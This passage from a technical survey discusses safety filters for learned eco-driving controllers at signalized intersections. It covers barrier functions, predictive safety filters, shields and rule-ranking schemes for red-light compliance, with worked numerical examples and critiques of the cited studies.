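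Now the policy proposes full braking at 4 m/s². To keep the current green, the filter would have to change this to 0.22 m/s². The program for the next green requires braking of at least 2.8 m/s², so it accepts full braking unchanged, and the filter therefore picks the next green. After 0.1 seconds, the car is at 5.8 m/s, which is too slow for the current green and too fast for the next, so it has left both safe sets.

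This car can still stop easily. But a policy that keeps switching its choice could keep the car between the two sets while the speeds they require move further apart, and eventually neither program might have a solution. The filter could prevent this by considering only greens whose safe sets already contain the car, provided there is at least one.

#### Time steps and vanishing denominators

Forward invariance assumes that the controller adjusts the acceleration continuously, but Yang and colleagues update it every 0.1 seconds. With their gain of 1, this does little harm. In this section's first calculation, braking at the limit of 1.69 m/s² for one step lowers h from 1.5 to 1.349, which is still positive and only slightly below the 1.357 that the continuous condition would leave. A gain above about 10 would let h become negative within one step.

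A definition for discrete steps avoids the problem. He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, use a condition that amounts to

h(next step) ≥ βh(this step),

where β is at most 1. The value in the example is about 0.9. Neither version covers a delay between the command and the braking.

The denominators magnify small errors just before a deadline. In the passing barrier, T shrinks to zero as the deadline approaches. While h is at least zero, the distance to the line shrinks with it, so the fraction stays finite. But with 0.1 seconds left, an error of 1 m in the car's position changes the required speed by 10 m/s, and a car that is 0.5 m/s too slow needs to accelerate at 5.5 m/s², which is more than the limit.

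After the deadline, T is negative. If the car has not reached the line, the fraction is also negative, so h is positive and the formula classes the car as safe even though it has just missed the green. The software therefore has to discard the passing barrier by the deadline, a step the paper does not describe.

#### The missing buffer

Yang and colleagues do not give a value for B, which is needed to interpret their disturbed runs. The passing barrier brings the car to the line B seconds before the expected start of the red. If the red starts 2 seconds early, a B of at least 2 seconds prevents a violation, provided that the other requirements hold. With a smaller B, the barrier alone would not have ensured the result, and the cars must have had some other margin, such as a tendency to drive faster than the minimum.

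A 2-second buffer would also use up between a sixth and a fifth of each green in these simulations. It protects only the end of the green. The waiting barrier allows the car to reach the line at the exact moment the green should start, so even a slightly late green could lead to a violation. The disturbed runs do not test this error, and the paper leaves uncertainty in the signal timing to future work.

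### A barrier that accounts for braking and acceleration

Tzortzoglou and Beaver derive barriers for the same two tasks but take into account that the car can change speed. Let D be the distance to the line, u the greatest acceleration or braking, T the time until the window closes and T_g the time until it opens. Their conditions are

v ≥ D/T − uT/2 to arrive before the window closes,
v ≤ D/T_g + uT_g/2 to arrive after it opens.

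The upper limit is the same as the earlier condition for the recoverable set during a red, if the brakes respond without delay. If h again stands for the margin in each condition, the limits on acceleration simplify to

a ≥ u − h(κ + 1/T) and a ≤ −u + h(κ + 1/T_g).

At the edge of the safe set, the first formula requires full acceleration and the second requires full braking, and the car can do both. The formulas differ from the limits of Yang and colleagues only in the extra u, but the safe set is much larger. According to a theorem in the paper, a car that satisfies both limits crosses within the window.

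However, the upper limit needs a correction. If u is 4 m/s², it allows the car 150 m away with 15 seconds of red left to travel at 40 m/s. The car would stop after 10 seconds, 50 m past the line. In the model, it could then reverse and return to the line as the light turned green, so it satisfies the formula while running the red light.

Tzortzoglou and Beaver rule this out with another theorem. The crossing-time limit is safe only if

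T_g ≤ √(2D/u),

which is 8.7 seconds here. While more of the red remains, the controller places an imaginary stopped car at the line and applies the ordinary rule against rear-end collisions, which limits the speed to √(2uD), or 35 m/s. This is the highest speed from which the car can still stop in 150 m. They prove that the controller switches between the two braking rules at most once, so it does not alternate between them.

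With this barrier, a car at 13 m/s is well inside the safe set, and the gain determines how early it has to slow down. With a gain of 0.01, it would have to brake immediately at 1.3 m/s². With a gain of 0.05, it would have to brake at only 0.4 m/s², and with a gain of 0.1 it would not have to brake yet. In the paper's simulations of an intersection with 5,000 vehicles per hour, the higher gains shortened the average time in the 200 m zone from 57.7 to 55.8 seconds because cars braked later.

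Tzortzoglou and Beaver also claim that their program always has a solution. If a slow vehicle ahead makes the chosen green unreachable, the controller picks a later one, which always exists because the signal repeats. But they do not prove that the car can still stop and wait for it. A car travelling at 18 m/s needs 32 m to stop, even at their braking limit of 5 m/s². If it is 20 m from the line when the vehicle ahead brakes, it may be unable either to pass in time or to stop before the line.

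Their theorems also assume that messages arrive without noise or delay, and their results tables report travel times but not violations. The proposed acceleration in their program comes from a simple formula that moves the car's speed towards a desired value. A learned policy could replace this formula without changing the constraints, because the filter does not depend on where the proposal comes from. Of the two designs, this one is the better basis for a red-light filter, since it doesn't forbid approaches from which the car can comfortably stop.

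### Barriers as a training signal

A designer can also use a barrier only in training. Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, subtract a penalty proportional to how much each proposed action violates the barrier condition, up to 1. For the passing barrier at a traffic light, the violation would be how far the proposed acceleration falls below the lowest permitted one. This is also the correction that Yang and colleagues square and penalize. The policy receives this penalty at the step where the mistake happens, unlike an ordinary red-light penalty.

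Xu and Alrifaee tested the idea on simulated model-scale cars at an intersection without signals, using barriers for other cars and the edges of the road. Each run gained a point for every car that got through, and lost a point for every collision and a small amount for uncomfortable driving. Over all the settings tried, the barrier-based reward averaged 7.2 points, compared with −2.8 for a reward based on distance to other cars and −2.3 for one based on time to collision. With the best settings for each, the barrier-based reward scored 8.5, the distance reward 4.5 and the time-to-collision reward 7.7, so the main advantage of the barrier-based reward over the time-to-collision reward was that it needed less tuning.

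They also calculated how much a barrier filter would have corrected each policy, without applying the correction. On their scale, the correction would have been 1.3% for the best policy trained on barriers, 1.9% for the one based on time to collision, and 10.0% for the distance-based one. Training on barriers therefore reduces the need for a filter but doesn't eliminate it, and a policy that runs without a filter has no guarantee.

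Xu and Alrifaee leave the filter out because solving for many interacting cars at once can be too slow. A filter for a red light avoids this problem because it only has to clip one number. A designer can therefore train the controller with the barrier and also keep the filter running when the car drives. The filter then seldom has to intervene, and the car drives more smoothly.

An ordinary barrier filter needs a model of the vehicle to work out the effect of an action. He and colleagues avoid this by training a function that takes a state and an action and classifies the action as safe or unsafe, using only recorded or simulated transitions from one step to the next. If an expert controller that is already safe guides the training, they can prove that the constraints hold as long as the learning errors stay within a known bound. Their reinforcement learning version needs no expert, but its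 errors could in principle be unlimited, and they claim no formal guarantee for it. For a car approaching a light, the equations of motion are simple enough that a calculated barrier is usually the better choice. A learned one might help with effects that the simple model leaves out, such as slow brakes, but the designer would have to bound the learning error before relying on it.

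## Checking a complete stopping plan before each action

A barrier limits the current acceleration without explicitly planning the rest of the approach. A *predictive safety filter* accepts an action only if it can find a complete plan that starts from the state the action leads to, obeys every rule, and ends in a safe state. At a red light, the obvious safe state is to be stopped behind the line.

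### One step of the filter

*Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) describes a simple version. The controller always keeps one verified plan in memory, which is a list of accelerations ending in a safe state. For a traffic light, each time step would go as follows:

1. Take the acceleration that the policy proposes.
2. Predict the car's position and speed one step later.
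3. Search for a plan from there that stops before the line, or that crosses it lawfully and ends safely beyond it.
4. If there is such a plan, execute the proposed acceleration and store the new plan.
5. Otherwise, execute the next acceleration of the stored plan.

"Safely beyond" means that the plan ends with the car clear of the intersection and still able to stop before the next line.

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, turn this yes-or-no test into an optimization. For a car, it would be

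minimize (a₀ − â)² over a₀, a₁, …, a_(N−1),

where â is the policy's proposal and N is the number of steps in the plan. The plan must follow the motion model, respect all limits and end in the *terminal set*, a set of states from which a known controller can keep the car safe. The car executes only a₀, and the filter solves the problem again at the next step. This is a form of *model predictive control*, in which a controller repeatedly plans several steps ahead and executes only the first action.

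### Two steps with numbers

A car is 48 m from the stop line, travelling at 15 m/s. The light will turn red in 2.5 seconds and stay red for 30 seconds. The filter uses steps of 0.5 seconds and assumes the car can brake at up to 3 m/s² with no response delay. Even at the speed limit of 18 m/s, the car would cover only 45 m before the light turns red, so it has to stop.

At the first step, the policy proposes accelerating at 1 m/s². This would put the car 40.375 m from the line at 15.5 m/s. It could then stop in 40.125 m by braking at 3 m/s² for ten steps and at 1 m/s² for one more. This plan stops the car 0.25 m short of the line, so the filter accepts the acceleration and stores the plan.

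At the second step, the policy proposes holding 15.5 m/s. The car would then be 32.625 m from the line and would still need 40.125 m to stop. Although the light is not yet red, the filter rejects the proposal and follows the stored plan, braking at 3 m/s². This leaves the car 33 m from the line, moving at 14 m/s. The ten remaining steps of the plan cover 32.75 m, so the car will still stop 0.25 m short of the line.

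The optimizing version would have braked at 2.9 m/s² in the second step, the gentlest braking that still leaves a way to stop. The two versions differ more when a proposal is only slightly too fast. If the policy had proposed 2 m/s² in the first step, the optimizing version would have reduced it to 1.09 m/s², while the simple version would have switched to its stored plan, which might begin with hard braking.

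### Why one verified plan is enough

Suppose the controller has a verified plan at some step. If the filter accepts the policy's action, it has found a verified plan that starts from the next state. If it rejects the action, the car executes the first action of the stored plan, and the rest of that plan starts from the state the car reaches. In both cases the controller has a verified plan at the next step. By induction, a car that starts with a verified plan has one at every later step and never has to execute an unchecked action.

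The stored plan gets one step shorter with each rejection. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore solve the problem over a shorter horizon, for which the rest of the old plan is always a solution. If the plan runs out, the car is in the terminal set and the known controller takes over. *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2019) suggests the neighbourhood of a stable resting state as one such set. For a car standing behind the line, the controller only has to keep the brakes on.

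The search can fail without danger because the stored plan remains valid. If the solver runs out of time or misses a plan that exists, the filter becomes more cautious than necessary.

The argument relies on several assumptions:

- The car has a verified plan when the filter takes over.
- The motion model and the measurements of position and speed are exact, or the plan has enough margin for their errors.
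- The brakes can deliver the planned deceleration on time.
- The terminal set really is safe for as long as the car stays there.
- No new obstacle or restriction invalidates the stored plan. A plan that stops behind the line stays lawful whatever the signal does, but a plan to pass fails if the red comes early.

If the first assumption fails, the optimization has no solution and there is no stored plan to use instead. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) extends the filter so it can recover from bad starting states and unexpected disturbances. Recovery helps a car that is following too closely or going slightly too fast, but it cannot undo a red-light violation.

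### Leaving room for errors

A real car never follows its plan exactly. *Tube-based* predictive control plans for an idealized car and uses feedback to keep the real car close to that plan. The tube is the region around the plan in which the real car will stay if each disturbance is within a known bound.

In a simplified example with one variable, disturbances move the car by up to 0.1 m per step relative to its plan, and feedback removes a fifth of the existing error at each step. The largest possible error e then satisfies e = 0.8e + 0.1, so it is 0.5 m. If the plan has the car stopping at least 0.5 m before the line, the real car cannot cross it.

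The plan must also leave braking capacity for feedback corrections. If these corrections can take up to 0.4 m/s² and the brakes are limited to 3 m/s², the plan may use only 2.6 m/s². Stopping from 15.5 m/s then takes 46 m instead of 40 m. In this example, the position error adds only another half a metre.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Eco-Driving Control for Mixed Traffic Flows With Disturbances* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to eco-driving, but it constrains only the distance and speed difference to the car ahead, and its simulations have no traffic lights. The filter plans 25 seconds ahead in half-second steps. Without the filter, the policy collided with the car ahead 231, 147 and 2,048 times in three training runs before it learned to avoid collisions. Lu, Li and colleagues report that with the filter, the constraints held both during and after training.

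The filter did not increase energy use. Over 1,626 test cases, the learning car and the human-driven car behind it used an average of 1,031 kJ per km with the filter and 1,040 without it. The average was 1,157 with a tube-based controller that had no learned policy.

The safety proof is less complete than these results suggest. It assumes that the planning problem has a solution but doesn't show that one always exists. The distance constraint as printed also requires the gap in metres to be at least 0.5v − 2, which below 4 m/s permits a negative gap, meaning a collision. The proof covers only the constraint as written, so the filter would not detect an error in it.

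Wabersich and Zeilinger instead tighten the limits gradually along the plan. In their pendulum simulation, the tightening grows from zero at the first step to 38% at the twentieth. At that rate it would reach 100% after about 58 steps and leave no permitted states, so a longer horizon is not always better. They prove that for any amount of tightening, the filter can tolerate a small enough model error, but they chose the actual amounts by simulation. The filter kept the pendulum within its limits while the controller learned to swing it up, which took eight attempts, or about 30 seconds of data.

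Both methods assume that the controller can measure the state, possibly with bounded noise. *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems* (2022) addresses systems in which the controller has to estimate the state from other measurements, such as a car that works out its distance to the stop line from satellite positioning and a map.

### Supervising a learned speed planner

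In *Ecological Velocity Planning through Signalized Intersections* (Pozzi, Bae and colleagues, 2020), a network trained by reinforcement learning chooses the speed of a plug-in hybrid, and a model predictive controller supervises it "to guarantee traffic light compliance". In simulation, the learned controller outperformed two benchmark controllers and worked well at a variety of intersections.

The compliance claim depends on the supervisor's design, so it needs the same assumptions as the induction argument. Beating the benchmarks doesn't show how much extra energy the vehicle uses because of the supervisor. Measuring that would require testing the same policy with and without the supervisor, and counting the red lights it runs without it.

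### Projecting actions onto a permitted set

A *safe layer* replaces each proposed action with the nearest one in a permitted set, much as a barrier filter does, without planning ahead. Li and colleagues, at the Beijing Institute of Technology, place such a layer after a learned policy for connected electric cars. At every step, the layer checks the linear limits mentioned earlier, so the policy does not have to learn the signal rule from rare, late penalties.

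The reported experiments had no violations during or after training. The policy used 11.03% less energy than conventional reinforcement learning at a similar average speed, and reached 90.37% of the global optimum's performance. The layer reduced performance by at most the remaining gap of almost 10%, some of which may come from imperfect learning.

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Method for Urban Eco-Driving*, from the same institute, reports a larger energy saving of 17.4% compared with the same learning algorithm without a safe layer. In its traffic simulations, the layer eliminated all the collisions that occurred with the baseline controllers, though collision counts do not measure red-light compliance. The layer can save energy because it replaces the high penalties that, according to the paper, make policies too conservative.

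Yang and colleagues object to an earlier design of this type because its constraints cover only the current time step, which may not keep the car safe later. But checking one step is enough if, from every state in the permitted set, the car has an available action that keeps it in the set.

Linear limits can have this property. The waiting barrier from the previous section does, because a car at its edge can stay within it by holding its speed. Without timing information, a limit of the form D ≥ cv, where D is the distance to the line, also works if c is large enough. A car at the edge of this limit has to brake at v/c to stay inside, so c must be at least v_max/b. With a top speed of 18 m/s and braking of 3 m/s², c is 6 seconds. The linear check is simple, but it requires a car at 18 m/s to be at least 108 m from the line, twice the 54 m it needs to stop.

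Some designs use the check mainly to teach the policy. Ban, Angah and colleagues (2020), in *Vehicle-Traffic Control with Limited-Capacity Connected/Automated Vehicles*, describe a "checking-feedback-learning" framework for eco-driving that encourages the policy to learn safe behaviour and consistent decisions, though encouragement alone has the same weakness as a penalty. They also tested their controller, combined with adaptive signal timing, on a platform that links simulated traffic to a small physical car.

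### Removing actions with a finite model

A *shield* overrides a learned policy when the policy's action would lead to unsafe behaviour. One way to build a shield is to describe the car and the signal with a finite number of states and calculate in advance which actions are safe in each. The calculation starts by marking every state that breaks a rule. It then repeatedly marks the states in which every action leads to a marked state, until there are none left to mark. In the remaining states, the shield removes any action that leads to a marked state.

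If the car's acceleration is always a whole number from −3 to 3 m/s² and each step lasts 0.5 seconds, every position the car can reach is a multiple of 0.125 m. A model covering the last 200 m before the line, speeds up to 18 m/s and a 60-second signal cycle has about 7.1 million states, few enough for an ordinary computer to check them all. In the first step of the worked example, the shield would remove accelerations of 2 and 3 m/s². In the second step, it would leave only full braking at 3 m/s², slightly harder than the optimizing filter's 2.9 m/s².

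A real car's position and speed usually fall between grid points. When checking a plan to stop, the shield can safely round to a point slightly closer to the line and slightly faster. For a plan to pass before the red, the safe rounding is to a point slightly farther from the line and slightly slower, so the shield needs a separate check for each kind of plan.

The main limitation is that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Adding the distance and speed of the car ahead at the same resolution raises the count to about 420 billion. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) identify the same growth in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method that calculates the largest safe set for continuous motion, usually on a grid.

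They also describe *model predictive shielding*, which avoids the grid. It simulates one fixed backup policy from the next state and accepts the proposed action if the simulation ends safely. For a single light on an open road, braking as hard as permitted and accelerating to the speed limit and holding it are the only two backup policies needed, because no other policy stops in a shorter distance or gets past the line sooner. Both simulations have simple formulas, so the filter reduces to the two conditions for the recoverable set.

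### A safe set learned from data

A predictive filter can use a shorter plan if its terminal set also includes states in which the car is moving but can still stop in time. For red lights, the braking formula provides such a set. Finding one is harder for a hybrid that must also keep its battery charge within limits on a road with many lights.

*Safe Model-Based Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Eco-Driving*, the follow-up to Zhu and colleagues' study at Ohio State, learns an approximation of the set of safe states using deep generative models, which are networks trained to reproduce the distribution of their examples. A trajectory optimizer plans with a physical model of the car, and a learned value function estimates what happens after the plan ends. Using the learned set removes the need for a separate reward for obeying the constraints, which was a main difficulty of the earlier study.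 According to the paper, the set guarantees a feasible trajectory.

That guarantee depends on the accuracy of the approximation. If the network wrongly includes a state from which the car cannot stop, a plan may end there and the induction argument fails. Testing on random states can miss such errors, even if the network classifies 99.9% of those states correctly. An optimizer searches for the plan that scores best rather than sampling states at random. Arriving at a light slightly too fast often scores better than slowing down, so the optimizer may favour the states that the network has wrongly included.

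The planner for uncertain positioning described earlier builds its set from data but still has a proof, because it checks each recorded state before adding it. A generative model does not check states this way. *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers*, which also uses generative models, constrains only the probability of reaching an unsafe state and measures how often simulated runs are safe.

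A designer can make a learned set safe to use by verifying it after training. For one light, the set depends on distance, speed and time, and the designer could check it completely with the finite model above. Alternatively, the controller can use the learned set only to choose between plans, and require every plan to end with the car stopped or provably able to stop. The learned set then affects energy use, but an error in it cannot cause a violation.

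### Choosing between a plan and a barrier

| Filter | Prepared in advance | Work at each step | Main reason for excess caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | A function and a proof that an action always satisfies its condition | A small optimization, here clipping one number | The safe set usually covers only part of the recoverable set |
| Safe layer | A permitted set that the car can always stay in | One projection | Simple limits approximate a curved boundary |
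| Finite-model shield | A list of safe actions for each state | One lookup | Rounding to the grid |
| Predictive filter | A safe ending for every plan | A search over the whole plan | Margins for error and a limited horizon |

The strongest argument for the predictive filter is that the search produces its safe set, so the designer does not have to find a formula for it. Schoellig and colleagues note that barrier functions are generally hard to construct for nonlinear systems, whereas a predictive filter can start from a small, simple terminal set. The proof also stays the same when the designer adds a lower speed limit or a second light, as long as every plan still has a safe ending. In the earlier example of two stop lines 50 m apart, a car crossing the first at 18 m/s has no room to stop before the second. The predictive filter would detect this and slow the car in advance, but a barrier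 for the first line alone would not.

Checking a complete plan before each action takes computing time. Schoellig and colleagues point out that the problem is a quadratic program if the motion is linear and the constraints and terminal set have flat sides. The simple car model meets these conditions once the filter has decided whether to stop or pass, provided its terminal set has flat sides. But the number of stop-or-pass combinations still doubles with each additional light on the route.

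A predictive filter can also intervene later and more abruptly than a barrier. For the car 150 m away at 13 m/s, Yang and colleagues' barrier requires braking of 3.2 m/s² at once. The predictive filter would not need to intervene until about 28 m from the line, when the car would have to brake at close to 3 m/s². If the filter planned with a limit of 1.5 m/s², it would intervene at about 56 m, making the stop gentler and leaving harder braking available if needed. A barrier based on the stopping distance permits similar approaches, and the designer can adjust its gain to set how gradually the braking begins.

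Some evidence suggests that planning handles errors better than formulas do. *Robustness and Resilience Evaluation of Eco-Driving Strategies at Signalized Intersections* (2026) finds that optimization-based controllers perform more consistently as disturbances vary. Formula-based controllers may do as well in normal conditions but are more sensitive to errors in execution and timing. However, the study compares whole eco-driving controllers, so its findings may not apply to a safety filter, which has a narrower task.

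A stopping-distance barrier is the better choice for one light on an open road, because checking a full stopping plan would give the same answer with more computation. A predictive filter is worth the extra computation when the car must handle closely spaced lights, changing speed limits and a queue ahead at the same time.

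## Deciding which rule gives way when they conflict

A safety filter can choose a permitted action only if one exists. When the car ahead brakes at the wrong moment, every available action may break a rule, and the controller needs a way to decide which rule to break.

### A conflict 24 m from the line

A car is 24 m from the stop line at 14 m/s, and its light turns red in 2.8 seconds. It can brake at up to 4 m/s² with no response delay. With a 1-second buffer, it has 1.8 seconds to cross the line, so it must average 13.3 m/s. The barrier that Yang and colleagues use for passing during the current green therefore requires an acceleration of at least −1.04 m/s².

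Now the car ahead, also at 14 m/s and with its rear bumper 13 m away, brakes at 8 m/s² and stops with its rear bumper 1.25 m past the line. To avoid hitting it, the following car has to brake fully at once. At 4 m/s² the following car needs 24.5 m to stop, so it crosses the line at 2 m/s, about 0.2 seconds after the light turns red, and stops half a metre beyond. If it obeyed the passing barrier instead, it would cross on green and hit the car ahead at about 12 m/s.

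A sensible designer would choose running the red light over a collision, so "never cross on red" cannot be absolute in this state. Waiting for the next green doesn't resolve the conflict either, because even if the red lasted only 5 seconds, the waiting barrier would require braking at more than 12 m/s².

Yang and colleagues' cars keep a larger gap, about 27 m at this speed, which makes such a collision unlikely. But the constraints can conflict well before a collision is imminent. If the car ahead is 28.3 m away and has slowed to 11 m/s, the car-following barrier requires braking of at least 1.18 m/s², while the signal barrier permits at most 1.04 m/s². The program then has no solution, although the car could cross on green by accepting a slightly shorter gap. The preferred gap should give way in this case, since the car can still obey the light and avoid a collision without it.

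The algorithm of Waqas and colleagues returns "failure" when no action satisfies the spacing, speed and signal constraints together, but the car still needs an acceleration for the next time step.

### Keeping out of the conflict

The best response is to act before the conflict arises. A car half a metre further back could still have stopped at the line. A car half a metre closer would have crossed just before the red, even under full braking. The conflict therefore exists only in a strip of road about 1 m long. If T is the time until the red and b the maximum braking, the strip has length

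(v − bT)²/(2b)  for T < v/b.

With 2 seconds left, the strip is 4.5 m long. With 3.5 seconds or more, it disappears.

When another car is close ahead, a car should therefore pass the last point where it can still stop at the line only if at least v/b seconds remain before the red. The car in the example passed that point with about 2.8 seconds left and needed 3.5, so it should have started to stop. On an open road it would have needed only 1.75 seconds to reach the line, so a closely following car can lose up to 1.75 seconds of usable green under this rule. A larger gap reduces this loss because the car ahead then stops further beyond the line.

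Harder braking also helps. At 4.1 m/s² the car would have stopped just before the line, so a designer who limits braking to 4 m/s² for comfort could allow more in an emergency. But a pedestrian can still step out beyond the line, or another car can cut in, so the controller also needs a way to handle conflicts that harder braking doesn't prevent.

### Slack variables bring the penalty back

A *slack variable* is an amount by which the controller may exceed a constraint, at a cost. For the red-light barrier, the filter would solve

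minimize (a − â)² + ρs²
subject to a ≥ −1.04 − s,  s ≥ 0,

where s is the slack, ρ its price and â again the policy's proposal. The limits on braking and the distance to the car ahead remain hard constraints. In the example, the filter now has a solution: full braking, with s = 2.96.

But the penalty also applies when the rules don't conflict. Suppose the road ahead is clear and the policy proposes braking at 3 m/s². A hard constraint would reduce this to 1.04 m/s². With slack and ρ = 10, the filter allows 1.22 m/s², which breaks the constraint even though the filter could have obeyed it. Increasing ρ makes the excess smaller but never removes it.

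A linear penalty, ρs, avoids this. As with the penalties discussed earlier, ρ can be finite. Once it is more than twice the correction the filter has to make, the filter uses slack only when there is no alternative. For accelerations between −4 and 4 m/s², any ρ above 16 is enough.

If the collision constraint has slack too, the weights determine how far each rule gives way. With equal quadratic costs, the filter would brake at 2.52 m/s², midway between the two rules' limits. If the car held that deceleration, it would still hit the car ahead at about 8 m/s.

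Even with a well-chosen penalty, slack removes the guarantee that the car stays in the safe set. A policy that habitually follows too closely will keep creating conflicts, and the filter will permit a breach each time. Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) note in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* that barrier programs easily become infeasible when control inputs have limits, and they criticize earlier relaxations for ignoring which constraints matter more.

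### Ranking the rules

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) proposes ranking the rules. In a *rulebook*, each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates it, with 0 for full compliance. No outcome counts as infeasible, so the car always has a least bad option. If the ranking is complete, the planner compares two outcomes on the highest-ranked rule and looks at the next rule only if they tie, which is called a *lexicographic* order. In one of the paper's examples, a car crosses a double line to avoid hitting an obstacle because the collision rule ranks higher.

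Researchers call this kind of approach *minimum-violation planning*. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) applied it to prioritized safety rules on an autonomous vehicle. But the term doesn't always imply a strict ranking. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) defines the goal as minimizing penalties attached to the rules, which could again let several small violations outweigh a large one.

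Xiao and colleagues combine a ranking with barrier functions. Their controller first tries to satisfy every rule. If that fails, it relaxes rules according to their priority, and by as little as possible. With collisions ranked first, red lights second and the preferred gap third, such a controller would give up some of the gap in the 28.3 m case and cross on green. In the 24 m case it would also have to relax the red-light rule.

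#### One number for a whole ranking

In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) sort each violation into a few levels and combine the levels into one number. Suppose c is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, r grades the red-light violation from 0 to 3, and d grades the delay from 0 to 7. The total is then 32c + 8r + d.

| Situation | Plan | c | r | d | Total |
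|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes | Brake fully, stop just past the line | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Car ahead brakes | Obey the passing barrier | 1 | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Long red, open road | Wait | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Long red, open road | Drive through | 0 | 3 | 0 | 24 |

The longest delay adds 7 and the mildest red-light violation adds 8, so no delay can justify running the light, whereas in Zhu and colleagues' reward a long enough wait could outweigh creeping over the line. The total here is still a weighted sum, but each rule's contribution is capped below one level of the rule above it.

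That protection fails if the planner averages totals over uncertain outcomes. A 10% chance of the worst red-light violation adds 2.4 to the average, less than the 7 added by waiting. The planner would have to compare the risk of a red-light violation separately, before it considers delay.

Levels also correct a weakness of strict ranking, which lets a trivial difference in a high rule override a large one in a lower rule. Halder and colleagues give the example of violation scores (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2), where strict ranking prefers the first pair. With levels, 3.005 and 3.006 would usually tie, so the choice would depend on the lower rule's scores.

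A test on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios compared scoring plans with a single number to solving for one rule after another. The sequential method found no solution in 51.3% of the scenarios. In principle a solution should always exist, because the best plan for the higher rules remains available. The failures probably come from the method's random search, which discards every sample that doesn't match the results already achieved for those rules. Where both methods succeeded, their plans were about equally good, but the sequential method took 4.9 seconds on average and the single-number method took 0.38. Even 0.38 seconds is longer than the planner's 0.2-second time step, and random search cannot guarantee the best plan.

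#### What the ranking leaves open

The designer still has to decide what makes one red-light violation worse than another. In the earlier dilemma-zone example, the car is 58 m from the line when the yellow begins. If it brakes, it crosses at 5.5 m/s, 1.7 seconds into the red. If it keeps going, it crosses at 18 m/s, 0.2 seconds into the red. Braking is the smaller violation if the score measures speed, and going is the smaller one if it measures lateness. With a yes-or-no score the two are equal, so the choice depends on a lower-priority rule. If that rule is to minimize delay, the car keeps going.

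If the speed limit is 18 m/s, the car can also accelerate at 0.9 m/s², reach 20.7 m/s and cross just before the light turns red. Under a strict ranking with signals above speed limits, the car chooses this plan, because it breaks only the lower-ranked rule. Many designers would not want a car that speeds up to beat a light, and they would have to add a rule against it.

Fault complicates the ranking further. Censi and colleagues rank avoiding collisions that the car causes above avoiding those that others cause. Suppose a car can stop for a red light, but the driver behind is too close to stop. The car will stop and risk being hit if the red-light rule ranks between the two collision rules, but it will run the light if the red-light rule ranks below both. Censi and colleagues think such priorities should ideally be set by national regulation based on public debate.

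### Officers, ambulances and broken signals

The law sometimes suspends the red-light rule. A hard constraint can allow for this by forbidding the car to cross on red unless a listed exception holds. The difficulty is detecting when an exception holds. The terms of the exceptions also vary between traffic codes, so the designer has to take them from the local code.

An officer's directions generally take precedence over the lights, so an officer can wave a car through on red or stop it on green. If the signal timing message reports only the programmed phases, a filter that relies on it alone will enforce the lights over the officer's directions. The car has to recognize the gestures with its own sensors and tell an officer from a pedestrian who is waving.

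Drivers must usually make way for an approaching ambulance, but this doesn't automatically permit them to cross on red. One of Halder and colleagues' twelve ranked rules requires the car to move aside and slow down when an ambulance is close. It ranks third, below respecting the vehicle's physical limits and avoiding collisions but above staying in lane.

Their list has no traffic-light rule, and the effect of adding one would depend on where it ranked. If it ranked above the ambulance rule, the first car at a red light would stay put even if the car was blocking the ambulance. If it ranked below, the car could drive across the whole intersection to improve its ambulance score by one level, provided it predicted no collision. A designer who wants to allow a small movement over the line should therefore set explicit limits on speed and distance.

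When a traffic signal is dark, no light is red, so the forbidden set S_red is empty and the literal constraint allows the car to cross at full speed. Many traffic codes instead require drivers to treat the intersection as an all-way stop or to follow the ordinary right-of-way rules. A cautious filter would treat a missing signal as red until the car has stopped and confirmed that the signal is dark, and then apply the local rule.

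If **a red light is stuck**, a car that treats red as an absolute constraint will wait forever. Some traffic codes let certain drivers proceed with care after a long wait. The car could flag a possible fault if the red lasts, for example, twice as long as the longest red in the light's schedule. But a long wait may also have a legitimate cause, such as a passing train.

The test for an exception has to be very reliable because real exceptions are rare. Suppose 1 in 10,000 red-light approaches is a real exception, and a detector recognizes 99% of these but also gives a false alarm on 0.1% of ordinary approaches. In a million approaches, it would detect 99 real exceptions and raise about 1,000 false alarms. If the car crossed every time the detector reported an exception, about ten in eleven crossings would be unlawful.

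Asking for approval can reduce this risk. Halder and colleagues recommend requiring a safety operator or an automated verification system to approve any deliberate violation. Without approval, the car should perform a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. A car waiting at a stuck signal has time to ask a remote operator, but the car 24 m from the line does not, so its designer has to decide the order of the rules in advance.

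### An absolute rule or a ranked one

An absolute rule has the advantage that anyone can check it. An auditor needs only the car's position, the time and the signal state, and every crossing on red counts as a failure. Developers can also try to prove that the controller never crosses on red. A ranking lets the developer excuse each violation, and a faulty exception detector could make many violations look justified.

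Supporters of ranking can answer that the absolute rule only hides the decision. In the 24 m case, the vehicle must break some rule whatever the specification requires, and if the program has no solution, the software's fallback determines the outcome. A ranking makes the choice explicit, so others can examine it.

The two approaches can be combined. The filter can prevent the learned policy from crossing on red to save time or energy, and rank only collision avoidance above the signal. A separate component, outside the policy's control, would have to authorize and record any exception. This keeps most of the simplicity of the absolute rule, because the auditor has to examine only the recorded exceptions and the emergency stops.

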